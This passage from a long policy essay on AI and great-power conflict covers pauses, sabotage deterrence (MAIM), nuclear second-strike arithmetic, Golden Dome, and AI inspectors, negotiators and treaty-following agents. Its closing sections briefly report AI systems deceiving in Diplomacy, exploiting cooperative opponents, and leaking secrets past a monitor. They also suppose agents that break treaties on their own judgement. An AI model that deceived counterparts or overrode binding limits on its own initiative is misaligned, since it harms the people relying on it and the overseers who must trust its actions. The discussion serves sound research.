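Cotton-Barratt warns that a badly timed pause could make the period after it more explosive. Kokotajlo describes one way this could happen. Companies would keep building data centres during a slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, states would resume the race with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much compute. The shift in power might then be faster than if nobody had slowed down, and more likely to lead to war.

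Plan A therefore tries to make progress reversible. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its new ones in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, but China would destroy its data centres first. The United States would likewise destroy its own in Mongolia. Both countries would then have roughly the compute they had before the deal, and neither would have to bomb the other's territory.

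Destroying the data centres could not fully restore the old situation, because the research that both sides had published would survive. It would also be ruinous once AI did most of a country's work. That gives both governments a strong reason to keep the agreement, but also a reason to doubt that the other would destroy its own data centres. A false alarm could cause enormous damage. The scheme would also fail if one government secretly kept enough compute at home.

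MIRI's proposed halt has a milder version of the same weakness. Scher and colleagues would let states keep their existing chips for permitted uses, so a state that left the agreement could start training dangerous systems quickly. Scrapping the chips and the factories that make them might delay such a state by a decade or more, but would cost much more and be harder to get states to accept. A one-month pause, like the one proposed before a global convention, would leave little time for compute to build up, but also little time for safety research.

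### Calls to slow down and Washington's response

Some of the people leading the race now want to slow it. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Evaluators could give governments better information about AI progress, but they would not slow it by themselves.

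The response from Washington was discouraging. Rendall and colleagues cite a news report from two days later in which President Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States would stay ahead of China. The industry was also divided. In August, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had stressed the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

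A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, so voluntary restraint is unlikely to last without government support. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them too. If he is right, acting first would put the United States at less of a disadvantage than opponents fear. But MIRI estimates that China could catch up in six months, so the United States might not have long to find out whether China would follow.

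### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of restraint that does not require anyone's consent. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutually assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. A state that expects this has less reason to try. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which comes after an attack, sabotage has to work in time to stop the project.

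Delaney separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is a prediction that fear of sabotage will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The second is a judgement that the safest path is for the United States and China to advance slowly together under this threat. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the world would be safer if nobody made such threats.

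Several researchers have criticised the proposal, including Peter Wildeford and Delaney, David Abecassis of MIRI, and RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied, and Delaney's later review draws on these exchanges. The two sides disagree mainly about whether states would know when to act, whether their attacks would work, and whether they could keep the conflict under control.

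#### Red lines

AI research becomes dangerous gradually, whereas a nuclear strike is an obvious event. One possible red line is when AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, but even that has no clear beginning. A government could expand its data centres and training runs in steps so small that none seemed to justify an attack.

The reply is that vague threats can still deter. Russia does not know what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Delaney thinks Russia would be bolder if it knew that nobody would respond. The comparison is reasonable if AI progress is slow, but in a fast transition a project might gain a decisive advantage before its rivals had agreed on what they were seeing.

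#### Effective attacks

Advanced AI now depends on a limited number of large data centres, which makes it relatively easy to disrupt. A government could respond by protecting its sites or spreading training across many places. Either would take time and money, which might help a rival catch up. A rival could also claim to have tampered with an AI system, and the owner might then hesitate to trust that system with military decisions.

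The six-month delay that Delaney counts as success could erase a narrow lead but not a lead of several years. The threat of sabotage would therefore work better when two states were already close in capability than when one was about to pull far ahead.

#### Controlled escalation

AI data centres also serve the wider economy and the armed forces, so the victim might see an attack on them as the start of a much larger war. In the worked example, waiting is worth 0.10 to the falling state if its rival's breakthrough arrives, and 0.28 if it never does. Suppose the state values a nuclear war at −0.4 (0.5 for an even chance of winning, minus a loss of 0.9). If sabotage carries a 10% risk of nuclear war, it needs at least a 31% chance of preventing the breakthrough for good to be better than waiting. At a 20% risk, it needs a 69% chance. Above a risk of about 26%, sabotage is worse than waiting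 even if it is certain to prevent the breakthrough.

These figures overstate the value of sabotage, since a delay of a few months is worth much less than permanent prevention. A delay is worth more if the two governments use it to negotiate. Delaney argues that if China feared superintelligence enough to attack American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects. That would make it easier for Washington to agree to a joint slowdown. If China kept racing while it sabotaged American data centres, Washington would be much more likely to retaliate.

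States could make escalation less likely by building data centres far from towns and military bases. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might also want to leave some projects less than fully secure, so that rivals could see what was happening and stop it without missiles. But weaker security would make a dangerous system easier to steal, and it conflicts with the RAND proposals to make the AI industry harder to disrupt.

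Sabotage is more plausible as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one, because an agreement could define the red lines in advance and let both sides check a suspicion before acting on it. MIRI's draft treaty depends partly on threats, since members could take other steps to disrupt a dangerous project if diplomacy and sanctions failed to stop it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further and compares the danger from a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to that of a mass nuclear exchange. Such a treaty could prevent a war over AI between its members but still lead them into one with a country that refused to join.

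People who agree on all these facts could still disagree about whether to encourage MAIM. Someone who thinks nobody can solve alignment without a long delay may accept a higher risk of war to get one, but someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy, or who strongly prefers a future led by the United States, has much less reason to accept that risk.

### The case for a secure lead

Some advocates think the democracies would be safer if they won the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Katzke and Futerman quote this along with his hope that American institutions would use such power to let "radically different values flourish". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the same year, Amodei similarly wanted a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military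 superiority". He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, and proposed offering AI's benefits to countries that supported the coalition.

In the same year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Supporters of such a programme doubt that any agreement with China could be reliable. After public figures called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues report that the institute cited Alibaba's chief executive, who had just announced a plan to pursue superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. His announcement is evidence of one company's ambitions, but it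 does not show that Beijing has decided to race. Rendall and colleagues also warn that the United States might not win a race.

A large lead could also let a country be more cautious, because it could spend time on safety without being overtaken. In the moratorium model, a leader that would win 88% of the time pauses against a racing rival once the harm from catastrophe exceeds about 1.4, while two equal states each do so only if the harm exceeds about 8.9.

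But the model leaves out the possibility that the laggard attacks. Katzke and Futerman argue that a lead large enough to allow caution would also frighten the rival, and that a lead small enough for the rival to hope to catch up would leave no time for caution. The leader could avoid this dilemma if the rival doubted that AI would be decisive or trusted the leader to leave it secure, but the rival's doubts may not last as AI improves. Offering benefits, as Amodei proposed, may reassure smaller countries, but China would have to trust a coalition seeking military superiority not to withdraw those benefits later.

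## Choosing which military technologies come first

A state that is falling behind has less reason to fear its rival's lead if it can still retaliate after any attack. Its ability to do so depends partly on which military technologies AI research produces first. If AI helped engineers to hide missile launchers and protect command networks before it helped them to find submarines, even a much weaker nuclear power might feel safe enough to hold off attacking. If the submarine trackers came first, the same state might have only months to decide whether to attack. Governments pay for much of the world's military research, so they have some influence over which technologies come first.

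### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He doubted that governments could prevent the development of a technology with large commercial value, at least in a world of many independent states with limited surveillance. An imperfectly enforced ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but with some weapons a single breach could be fatal. He thought governments could influence how quickly different technologies were developed, and perhaps in what order, for example by speeding up vaccines and sensors and delaying biological weapons. He considered an advance neutral if it helped attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country made it.

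Bostrom also wanted superintelligence early, because it could help manage other dangers. People who want to slow AI down disagree with that, but they can still accept his general idea that some technologies should come before others, and apply it to the weapons that AI helps to design.

The practice is much older than the name. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg describes the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era, who taught besieged cities how to defend themselves, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. He also reviews past attempts to ban technologies and finds that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority can decide. None of the bans he examined was completely effective, which is his main reason for putting more effort into speeding up protective technologies.

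Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a method for choosing among many technologies at once. They recommend looking for three kinds of helpful technology, each of which has a military equivalent:

- Defensive technologies reduce the harm that a dangerous technology can do, as a hardened command network does against cyberattack.
- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, as electronic locks do for nuclear weapons.
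- Substitutes do the same job with less risk. A missile on a hidden truck deters an attack as well as one in a known silo, and its owner has less need to fire it early.

Choosing which military technologies come first works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, citing clean energy as their model. Years of steady support for solar power, which Sandberg also discusses, helped cut the price of a panel by about 20% each time total shipments doubled. Weapons are a harder case because their buyers, unlike buyers of solar panels, have rivals who gain when the product fails.

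### How technology changes the temptation to attack

A government that buys weapons for its own protection often makes its neighbours less safe, and they arm in response. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that this "security dilemma" is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

The offence-defence balance affects arms races through cost. Suppose each state needs 50 cents to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If one state spends an extra $10 billion, its rival responds with $5 billion, the first state then adds $2.5 billion, and the extra spending levels off at a combined total of about $20 billion. If it takes $1.20 to offset each dollar, each response is larger than the one before, and spending keeps growing unless something else stops it.

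The balance between offence and defence also affects crises, because leaders have to judge whether to strike first or wait. In 1914 European generals thought that whichever army moved first could cripple the other's mobilisation, so they pressed their governments to hurry. Their countries' navies felt much less pressure, because submarines, mines and coastal forts made it foolish to attack an enemy's harbours, and each fleet prepared to defend itself. The generals were wrong, since trenches and machine guns gave defenders a huge advantage, but their belief still pushed Europe towards war. A technology can therefore raise the risk of war before it works, if leaders expect it to favour whoever attacks first.

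A strong defence does not make every government peaceful. After 1918, Britain and France expected defence to dominate and felt able to relax their military posture, while Germany looked for tactics that would break the stalemate.

Theorists also disagree about whether a small shift towards defence is an improvement. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do best when defence is very strong, because deterring attacks is cheap. They do worse when attack is very strong, but worst of all in between, where they pay for large armies and still fight large wars. Part of the argument is that wars are smaller and quicker when attack is easy. This may be true of conventional invasions, but a nuclear war could be very quick and still kill millions.

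#### When both sides invest more

AI could also change the balance by letting both sides do much more of what they already do. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when attacker and defender increase their investments together, the increase often helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, if a country can fortify only half its border, a large army can go around the wall. With more investment, the country can close the gap by fortifying the whole border.

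Their model of cyberattacks shows this with numbers. In one example, a piece of software has ten hidden flaws. The attacker and defender search for them at random, with equal effort, and nobody adds new flaws. The attacker can use any flaw that it has found but the defender hasn't.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can expect to use |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

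AI tools that search for software flaws could therefore make military networks less secure at first but more secure eventually. Defenders would benefit sooner if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws, and later or never if programmers added flaws faster than anyone removed them. This is a reason to let the defenders of nuclear command networks use the best tools before potential attackers have them.

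Missile defence probably does not follow the same pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a model in which every interceptor has some chance of missing. If each one hits 80% of the time and the defender fires two at every incoming missile, 4% of the missiles get through. Four would get through in an attack by 100 missiles and 40 in an attack by 1,000, although the ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same. They doubt a defender could ever put enough interceptors in the air to block every path, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think large swarms of defensive drones might manage it, since drones can coordinate, hover and attack several targets in turn.

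The model's example is a warship, but the result matters even more for cities, where a single nuclear hit is a disaster. The result is also partly reassuring, because the "attacker" may be a state retaliating after a first strike. In that case, a race between missiles and interceptors would tend to preserve the state's deterrent, at great expense.

### The arithmetic of a surviving deterrent

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Suppose a state has 100 missile launchers, and an attacker has a 98% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so at least one launcher survives 87% of the time. To reduce the chance that any survive to 10%, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher, which means lowering its failure rate from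 one in 50 to about one in 1,000.

| Launchers | Chance that at least one survives, at 98% each | Success rate per launcher needed to cut that chance to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 87% | 99.9% |
| 200 | 98% | 99.95% |

States with small arsenals are much easier to disarm, so they have more reason to worry about modest improvements in an opponent's sensors and missiles.

These figures assume that the launchers share no system that could fail. Suppose all 100 wait for orders from one command network, and the attacker has an even chance of disabling it. The chance of retaliation then drops from 87% to 43%. Buying another 100 launchers raises it only to 49%, while adding a second, separate network that is just as vulnerable raises it to 65%. An attacker with an 88% chance of disabling a single network could reduce the chance of retaliation to 10% without improving its missiles.

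If every launcher is on a submarine, one new way to detect submarines might expose them all. Suppose the method has a 98% chance of working on all of them and a 2% chance of working on none. Each submarine still faces a 98% risk, but the chance that at least one survives is 2%, instead of the 87% it would be if the risks were independent. This is a good reason to spread nuclear weapons among submarines, aircraft and mobile launchers on land.

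An attack can also fail because of a weakness that affects all its parts. If there is a 20% chance that faulty software or bad intelligence spoils the entire operation, the risk of retaliation is at least about 20%, however accurate the individual missiles are. The attacker cannot rehearse the whole operation against its rival's real forces to find such a fault.

### Protecting cities and protecting missiles

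Soviet leaders feared Reagan's proposed missile shield because it might have let the United States attack without suffering retaliation. Defences around missile launchers, by contrast, make a first strike less attractive by helping the launchers survive it.

Missile defenses for cities can make a first strike more tempting even if they work badly. An interceptor system that stopped half of all missiles would be almost useless against a full attack by 100 of them, since about 50 would land. But if its owner struck first and destroyed each launcher with 98% probability, only about two would be left to retaliate. The interceptors would then cut each launcher's chance of surviving and getting its missile through from 2% to 1%, which would raise the owner's chance of escaping retaliation altogether from 13% to 37%.

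A rival would see that a missile shield works best for a state that attacks first. It could build more missiles, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors detected an apparent attack, before anyone could confirm it. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this reasoning in 1972, when they agreed to strict limits on their defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States withdrew in 2002.

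The question to ask about any new technology, then, is whether it makes both sides more confident that they can afford to wait.

| Technology | Effect on the decision to wait | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| **Worth speeding up** | | |
| Secure command systems | Leaders can check a warning, because they will still be able to respond later | They also protect a state that plans to strike first |
| Hidden or mobile launchers | No attacker can be sure of finding them all | Inspectors find them harder to count |
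| Attack attribution | A victim is less likely to retaliate against the wrong country | A confident but wrong answer could cause a war |
| Cyber defence of nuclear systems | It removes a weakness that many weapons share | The same tools can find flaws to exploit |
| **Worth delaying** | | |
| Submarine tracking | It threatens weapons that owners count on to survive | Navies also need it to protect their ships |
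| Missile defence of cities | It rewards the side that strikes first | It can stop an accidental launch or a small attack |
| Weapons for disarming strikes | They put pressure on the other side to fire early | Ordinary precision missiles can serve the same purpose |
| Automated launch | It ensures retaliation but removes a human check on false alarms | It appeals most to states that fear losing their leaders |

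Survivability cannot be the only test, because automated launch strengthens a state's ability to retaliate but also makes war more likely. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent, and Rendall and colleagues think that weaker states that are losing ground might find automation attractive. Several governments have pledged to keep humans in control, but others may not do the same. Adversaries could also manipulate AI systems, and officials might trust those systems too much in a crisis. Better command systems could remove much of the demand for automation, because governments that expect their orders to get through have less reason to automate launch.

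Attribution matters because a country could attack a data centre or a command network without revealing itself. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, observes that deterrence by punishment works poorly against cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations when the attacker stays hidden. A third party could also make its attack look like an American or Chinese one.

### Golden Dome

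The United States is building a missile shield for its whole territory. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the programme that became Golden Dome. In May he put its cost at $175 billion and promised to have it working before the end of his term. Earlier American homeland defences were meant mainly for small attacks, such as one from North Korea. Trump's order also covers attacks by major powers and calls for interceptors in space, which could hit missiles soon after launch, before they release warheads and decoys.

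Beijing and Moscow responded much as the theory predicts. In a joint statement in May 2025, they called the project deeply destabilising and complained that it ignored the link between offensive and defensive weapons. Trump's order also promised to protect America's own ability to retaliate, which does nothing to reassure the states whose missiles the shield is meant to stop.

Russia had long been preparing for better American defences. James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, notes that concern about missile defence and the end of the 1972 treaty appears to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances underwater, where no missile shield can stop it. Fearon expects a near-perfect shield to encourage still worse alternatives, such as smuggling small nuclear bombs into an enemy's cities before a war.

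Golden Dome may never stop a large Russian or Chinese attack, but both countries have to plan for what the shield could become, and faster AI research makes that harder to judge. A Chinese planner in 2026 might reasonably worry that better sensors and guidance software will improve the interceptors within a few years, and that by then it will be too late to build more missiles. Supporters can point out that the shield might save a city from an accidental launch or an attack by a small nuclear power, but a smaller system designed for that purpose would frighten China and Russia much less. Placing interceptors first around American missile fields and command centres would also frighten them much less, because it would protect the deterrent without protecting the population from retaliation.

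### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

The case for choosing which military technologies come first is strongest if AI could threaten a nuclear deterrent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed deterrence by sabotage, treat this as a serious possibility. They suggest, for example, that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers by combining data from many sensors.

Fearon doubts that a disarming strike would succeed, largely because it would be so complex. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at almost the same moment, and thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned. Without realistic tests, even a superintelligent planner would have no good data for estimating the strike's chance of success. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data may be impossible for any computer.

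Intelligence also cannot remove every kind of uncertainty. If a commander picks a route by tossing a coin in a private room, no AI system can predict the route before the order goes out. Cyberattacks are also hard to rely on, because a state can keep its nuclear systems off outside networks and use randomised code tables printed on paper. Disabling a command network would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered.

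Fearon concludes that a large lead in AI would bring less coercive power than many people fear. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can hold out against a stronger opponent. Secure arsenals therefore do not rule out war, because two states that both care intensely about Taiwan could keep raising the risk until one of them lost control.

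Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reached a similar conclusion in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. They argued that AI was unlikely to give any government the near-certainty it would need to attack a major nuclear power, but that fear of such an attack could still lead states to expand their arsenals or take other dangerous precautions.

The sceptics have the better argument about a planned attack, but two parts of Fearon's case are weaker in a fast AI transition. He assumes that a threatened state will arrange its forces well and respond to each new danger, but building launchers and submarines takes years, and a lead in software might grow in months. Some of his countermeasures are also dangerous. A missile that needs no contact after launch is safe from hackers, but its owner can't call it back, and a bomb hidden in a foreign city could be stolen, discovered or set off by mistake. Fearon accepts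 that restoring a weakened deterrent might be risky as well as expensive. He also sees more danger in a crisis where each side fears the other will strike first than in a calmly planned attack.

Whichever side of these disagreements is right, nuclear powers have reason to improve their command systems and hide their launchers better. The need is urgent if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right. If Fearon is right, these measures would still make the strength of deterrence more obvious to leaders who might otherwise panic, at a modest cost.

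#### Conventional weapons

A war over Taiwan would probably begin with conventional weapons, where AI could change the balance more. Fearon guesses that AI would mostly help defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground or water, where better sensors and more accurate weapons would make them easier to find and hit. If both sides could break into each other's networks, neither could be sure that a complicated operation would work, which might make both more cautious.

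The danger would be greater if only one side had these abilities. AI that improved missile targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon recommends protecting these forces with the methods used for nuclear weapons, such as putting conventional missiles on submarines, trucks and aircraft that are hard to find. The United States would then have less reason to fire early in a crisis, and China would gain less by attacking first.

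### How governments could change the order

Research funding is the simplest way to start. A government could fund secure communications, attribution and cyber defence before submarine tracking. Sandberg points out that protective projects do not need everybody's approval, since one willing funder may be enough to produce a helpful technology, just as one careless developer may be enough to release a harmful one. He thinks money makes the most difference in neglected fields that already have a working technology to improve. An example is encryption that resists quantum computers, which researchers are trying to get into use before quantum computers can break current codes. It could protect military commands as well as bank accounts.

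Armed forces can apply the same priorities when they buy equipment. They could require a new command system to survive a simulated AI cyberattack before they accept it. Safety features added late often fail. For example, the United States ordered electronic locks for its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but the armed forces resented them and were slow to adopt them. According to one account, they may have set the codes to all zeros.

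Export rules can delay the spread of a technology that needs special hardware, such as advanced underwater sensors, but they do much less to delay software. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption, and largely failed because code was easy to copy and send abroad. Governments can also keep inventions secret. American law has allowed secrecy orders on sensitive patents since 1952, and these orders appear to have reduced later inventions based on the same ideas.

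Two rivals could agree to ban a weapon before either has it. A 1977 convention banned hostile uses of weather modification, and a 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind people, when such weapons seemed close to production. Both bans have largely held, but few armed forces strongly wanted either weapon. The 1972 limits on missile defence are a more relevant precedent, because both superpowers wanted defences and still held back for 30 years. A ban on sensors built to follow the other side's missile submarines would require similar restraint and be harder to check.

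Finally, a government that has developed several technologies can choose which to deploy first. It could strengthen its command network before putting interceptors around its cities, and tell its rival the schedule. It could also publish general methods for securing nuclear command systems so that the rival could use them. This would help the rival protect its deterrent, and a rival that trusts its own command system is less likely to fire because of a false alarm.

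### Where the approach may fail

Many of these technologies have more than one use. Underwater sensors can be used to study whales, protect a convoy or track a missile submarine. A program that finds flaws in a country's own networks will also find them in a rival's. Governments may therefore do better to control particular systems, such as a large sensor network near a rival's submarine bases, than to hold back whole fields of research. Weapons with built-in limits that allow only defensive use would help, but they are still largely an idea.

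People are also poor at predicting what an invention will do. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers then used it to help design stealth bombers. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, or when progress comes in small steps. By these criteria, the danger from a weapon designed only to destroy missile launchers is easier to predict than the danger from a general-purpose AI system that improves quickly and unexpectedly.

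Secrecy makes restraint hard to prove. Navies guard their knowledge of submarine detection, so a government that stopped working on it could not easily prove it had stopped. Showing hidden launchers to inspectors, meanwhile, makes them less hidden. The superpowers partly solved this problem by agreeing on totals and counting weapons at known bases, but AI software that improves tracking gives inspectors much less to count.

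A rival may also refuse to follow. That matters little for better command systems and mobile launchers, which benefit a state whatever anyone else does, but it is a much stronger objection to giving up submarine tracking or missile defence. Some American planners would want to be able to destroy Chinese missiles in a war, and would see a safer Chinese deterrent as a loss. Sandberg expects the approach to fail when states see it this way. Bostrom's exception for responsible countries makes the problem worse, since both governments are likely to think it applies to them.

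The hardest problem is that AI could speed up research on attack and defence alike. If both went ten times faster, a defence that would have arrived two years before the attack it protects against would arrive only about ten weeks before it. The order could even reverse, because AI speeds up research more easily than construction. Suppose a new kind of cyberattack on command networks needs ten years of research and no construction, while a secure replacement for the networks needs four years of research and three of construction. At today's pace, the defence arrives after seven years and the attack after ten. If AI makes research ten times faster but construction takes as long as before, the attack arrives after one year and the defence after about three and a half.

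Governments therefore need to start building defences before AI can design ideal ones. They could begin now with the parts that take longest to build, such as extra communication lines, mobile launchers and hardened command posts, and leave room to update the software. Once AI does most of the research, they could also give defensive projects more computing power than offensive ones. A secure network built with today's technology would be less advanced than one designed by superintelligence, but it would be in place during the years when leaders are most likely to doubt that their deterrent would survive.

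## AI tools for inspection, negotiation and decision-making

Governments could also speed up development of the AI tools that Cotton-Barratt proposes for inspection, negotiation, enforcement and advice, though they would need time to adopt and learn to trust them. Researchers have built a laboratory version of a sealed AI inspector, but an AI arbiter with authority over two great powers is still only an idea.

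### An inspector that forgets what it has seen

Human inspectors may learn things that would help an attacker, and nobody can erase their memories afterwards. An AI inspector could read the same secrets, give one short answer and then lose everything it had read. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, describe how this might work. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data safely, and the company wants to keep its code secret. Two governments could follow much the same steps:

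1. They agree on an AI model, the exact question, the material it may read and the only answers it may give, such as "yes" or "no".
2. Both check that a sealed computer is running that model with that question, and that it has no other connection to the outside.
3. The inspected state loads its secret files.
4. The model reads them and answers. A separate filter blocks anything except the agreed words.
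5. The operators wipe the computer's memory.

Very suspicious governments could go further. Shumailov and colleagues imagine building the model into a chip, X-raying the chip to compare it with its blueprints, and running it inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.

Cryptography can already answer some simple questions this way, such as which of two people is richer, and with stronger guarantees, but it works poorly on long, untidy documents. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) reports that running a language model under encryption can take hundreds of seconds for each word or part of a word. Its prototype instead uses the confidential computing that some chips already offer.

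Duddu and He found that this protection was not enough, because the model could still reveal secrets in its answers. They trained it to resist questions meant to extract secrets, and added a monitor that rewrites any answer that reveals too much. They report negligible leakage in three applications, while the model's performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. But they assume that everyone trusts the chip's manufacturer, such as Intel or Nvidia, and they leave out attacks that work out secrets from signals such as a chip's timing. Two banks might accept those conditions, but China is unlikely to accept them for loading military files onto an American chip.

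Both governments need to examine the AI model that does the inspecting to be sure what is running, but a government with a copy can also practise on it in private until it finds a way to disguise a violation. The model also cannot read files that its host never loads, so it would have to be used alongside the physical inspections and data-centre records described earlier.

Even one-word answers can reveal a lot if there are enough of them. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. If each answer halved the area where a missile launcher might be, 20 would narrow the search from all of China to about nine square kilometres. The governments would therefore have to agree on all the questions beforehand and limit how many each could ask.

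The inspector must also be accurate. Shumailov and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, a thousand random networks and asked whether each was correctly coloured, with no two linked points sharing a colour. When it approved a colouring it was right 83% of the time, but it approved only 14% of the correct ones. An arms inspector with that record would fail most compliant states. The result is now mainly of historical interest, but the same model did better at writing code to check the colourings, which suggests using ordinary software for precise questions and AI for documents that no simple program can interpret.

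### A negotiator that both sides can confide in

Governments can miss a good deal because each hides how little it would accept. In principle, each could tell a sealed AI system its true minimum, and the system would either announce a deal that both prefer to war or report that none exists.

The earlier game over 100 dollars shows why secrecy alone would not be enough. War is worth 30 dollars to each player. If both report this honestly and the system divides the remaining 40 equally, each gets 50. A player who falsely claims a minimum of 50 gets 60 instead. If both exaggerate and claim 55, the system finds no deal and they fight, even though they could have shared the money.

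An AI negotiator would be more useful if it could check what each side told it. In 1904 Japan could not prove its strength to Russia without revealing how it planned to win. An AI system that both governments trusted could have studied the Japanese plans and told the Tsar only that his forces in the Far East were weaker than he thought. The system would have needed military judgement that no AI has yet demonstrated, and the Tsar would have had to accept its assessment.

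AI could also search through far more possible bargains than diplomats have time to consider. Cotton-Barratt thinks many stakes that look indivisible are only hard to divide. In his example, one side wants the freedom to build any kind of AI and the other refuses to allow systems that could suffer. An AI negotiator might find terms that neither side had thought of, such as allowing certain systems only in places that both could inspect.

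Experiments give mixed evidence about how well language models would negotiate for governments. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), an AI built by Bakhtin and colleagues in 2022 negotiated impressively in Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, but also showed a worrying tendency to deceive. In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative even when hostile opponents made this disastrous. A government could therefore do badly by choosing the wrong model to represent it.

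Models also seem much more willing to compromise in some settings than in others. In the 21 nuclear crises that Payne (2026) simulated, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a state should cooperate with arms-control agreements. When a small follow-up test allowed the models to reject the listed answers, they did so in 14 of 24 cases and each time proposed conditional cooperation. That is encouraging, but proposing a conditional deal is much easier than finding one that two governments, their armed forces and their allies would all accept.

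### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Even a good deal can fail if one side later ignores it. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose that states build AI agents (systems that can plan and act on their own from instructions in ordinary language) to follow treaties. Such an agent would obey its government unless an order would break a particular treaty.

Before acting, the agent would look for any part of the treaty that the order might breach and consider the plausible ways to read it. If the text was unclear, it could consult other international law or the rulings of a tribunal set up under the treaty. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse the order if it was too high. For routine orders it could rely on rules of thumb, much as people seldom call a lawyer about everyday decisions.

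The treaty would have to define how much legal risk was acceptable, and even a low limit could permit many breaches. If an agent carried out 1,000 orders that each had a 5% chance of breaching the treaty, it would probably breach it about 50 times. The limit would have to be far stricter for an attack on a nuclear command network than for a late report.

Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that without such a system, AI agents could make treaties less reliable than they are now. A human official may refuse an illegal order, leak it to the press or worry about prosecution. An agent loyal only to its government would do none of these things. It might also break a treaty without being asked, because it judged that this would help its government. The injured state could not easily tell whether anyone had ordered the breach, and might assume that the other government had.

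If treaty-following agents worked, states could trust one another with fewer intrusive inspections. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that a promise to share the future benefits of AI could become almost irrevocable, but this seems too optimistic because a state that no longer feared its rivals could retrain its agents, switch to different ones or give the forbidden work to people. They acknowledge that a government might also evade the limits by using another department's agents. A rival would need to know that every important agent was following the treaty and would keep following it, so secret data centres would still be a problem. The idea is more promising while the two sides are close in power and each can still punish the other for removing the restrictions.

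AI systems have become fairly good at writing legal arguments. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe an experiment in which AI-written briefs were submitted anonymously to a leading international law competition in 2025. Judges gave the briefs average to superior scores, including a few that were nearly perfect, but the briefs' legal analysis was weaker than their organisation and clarity.

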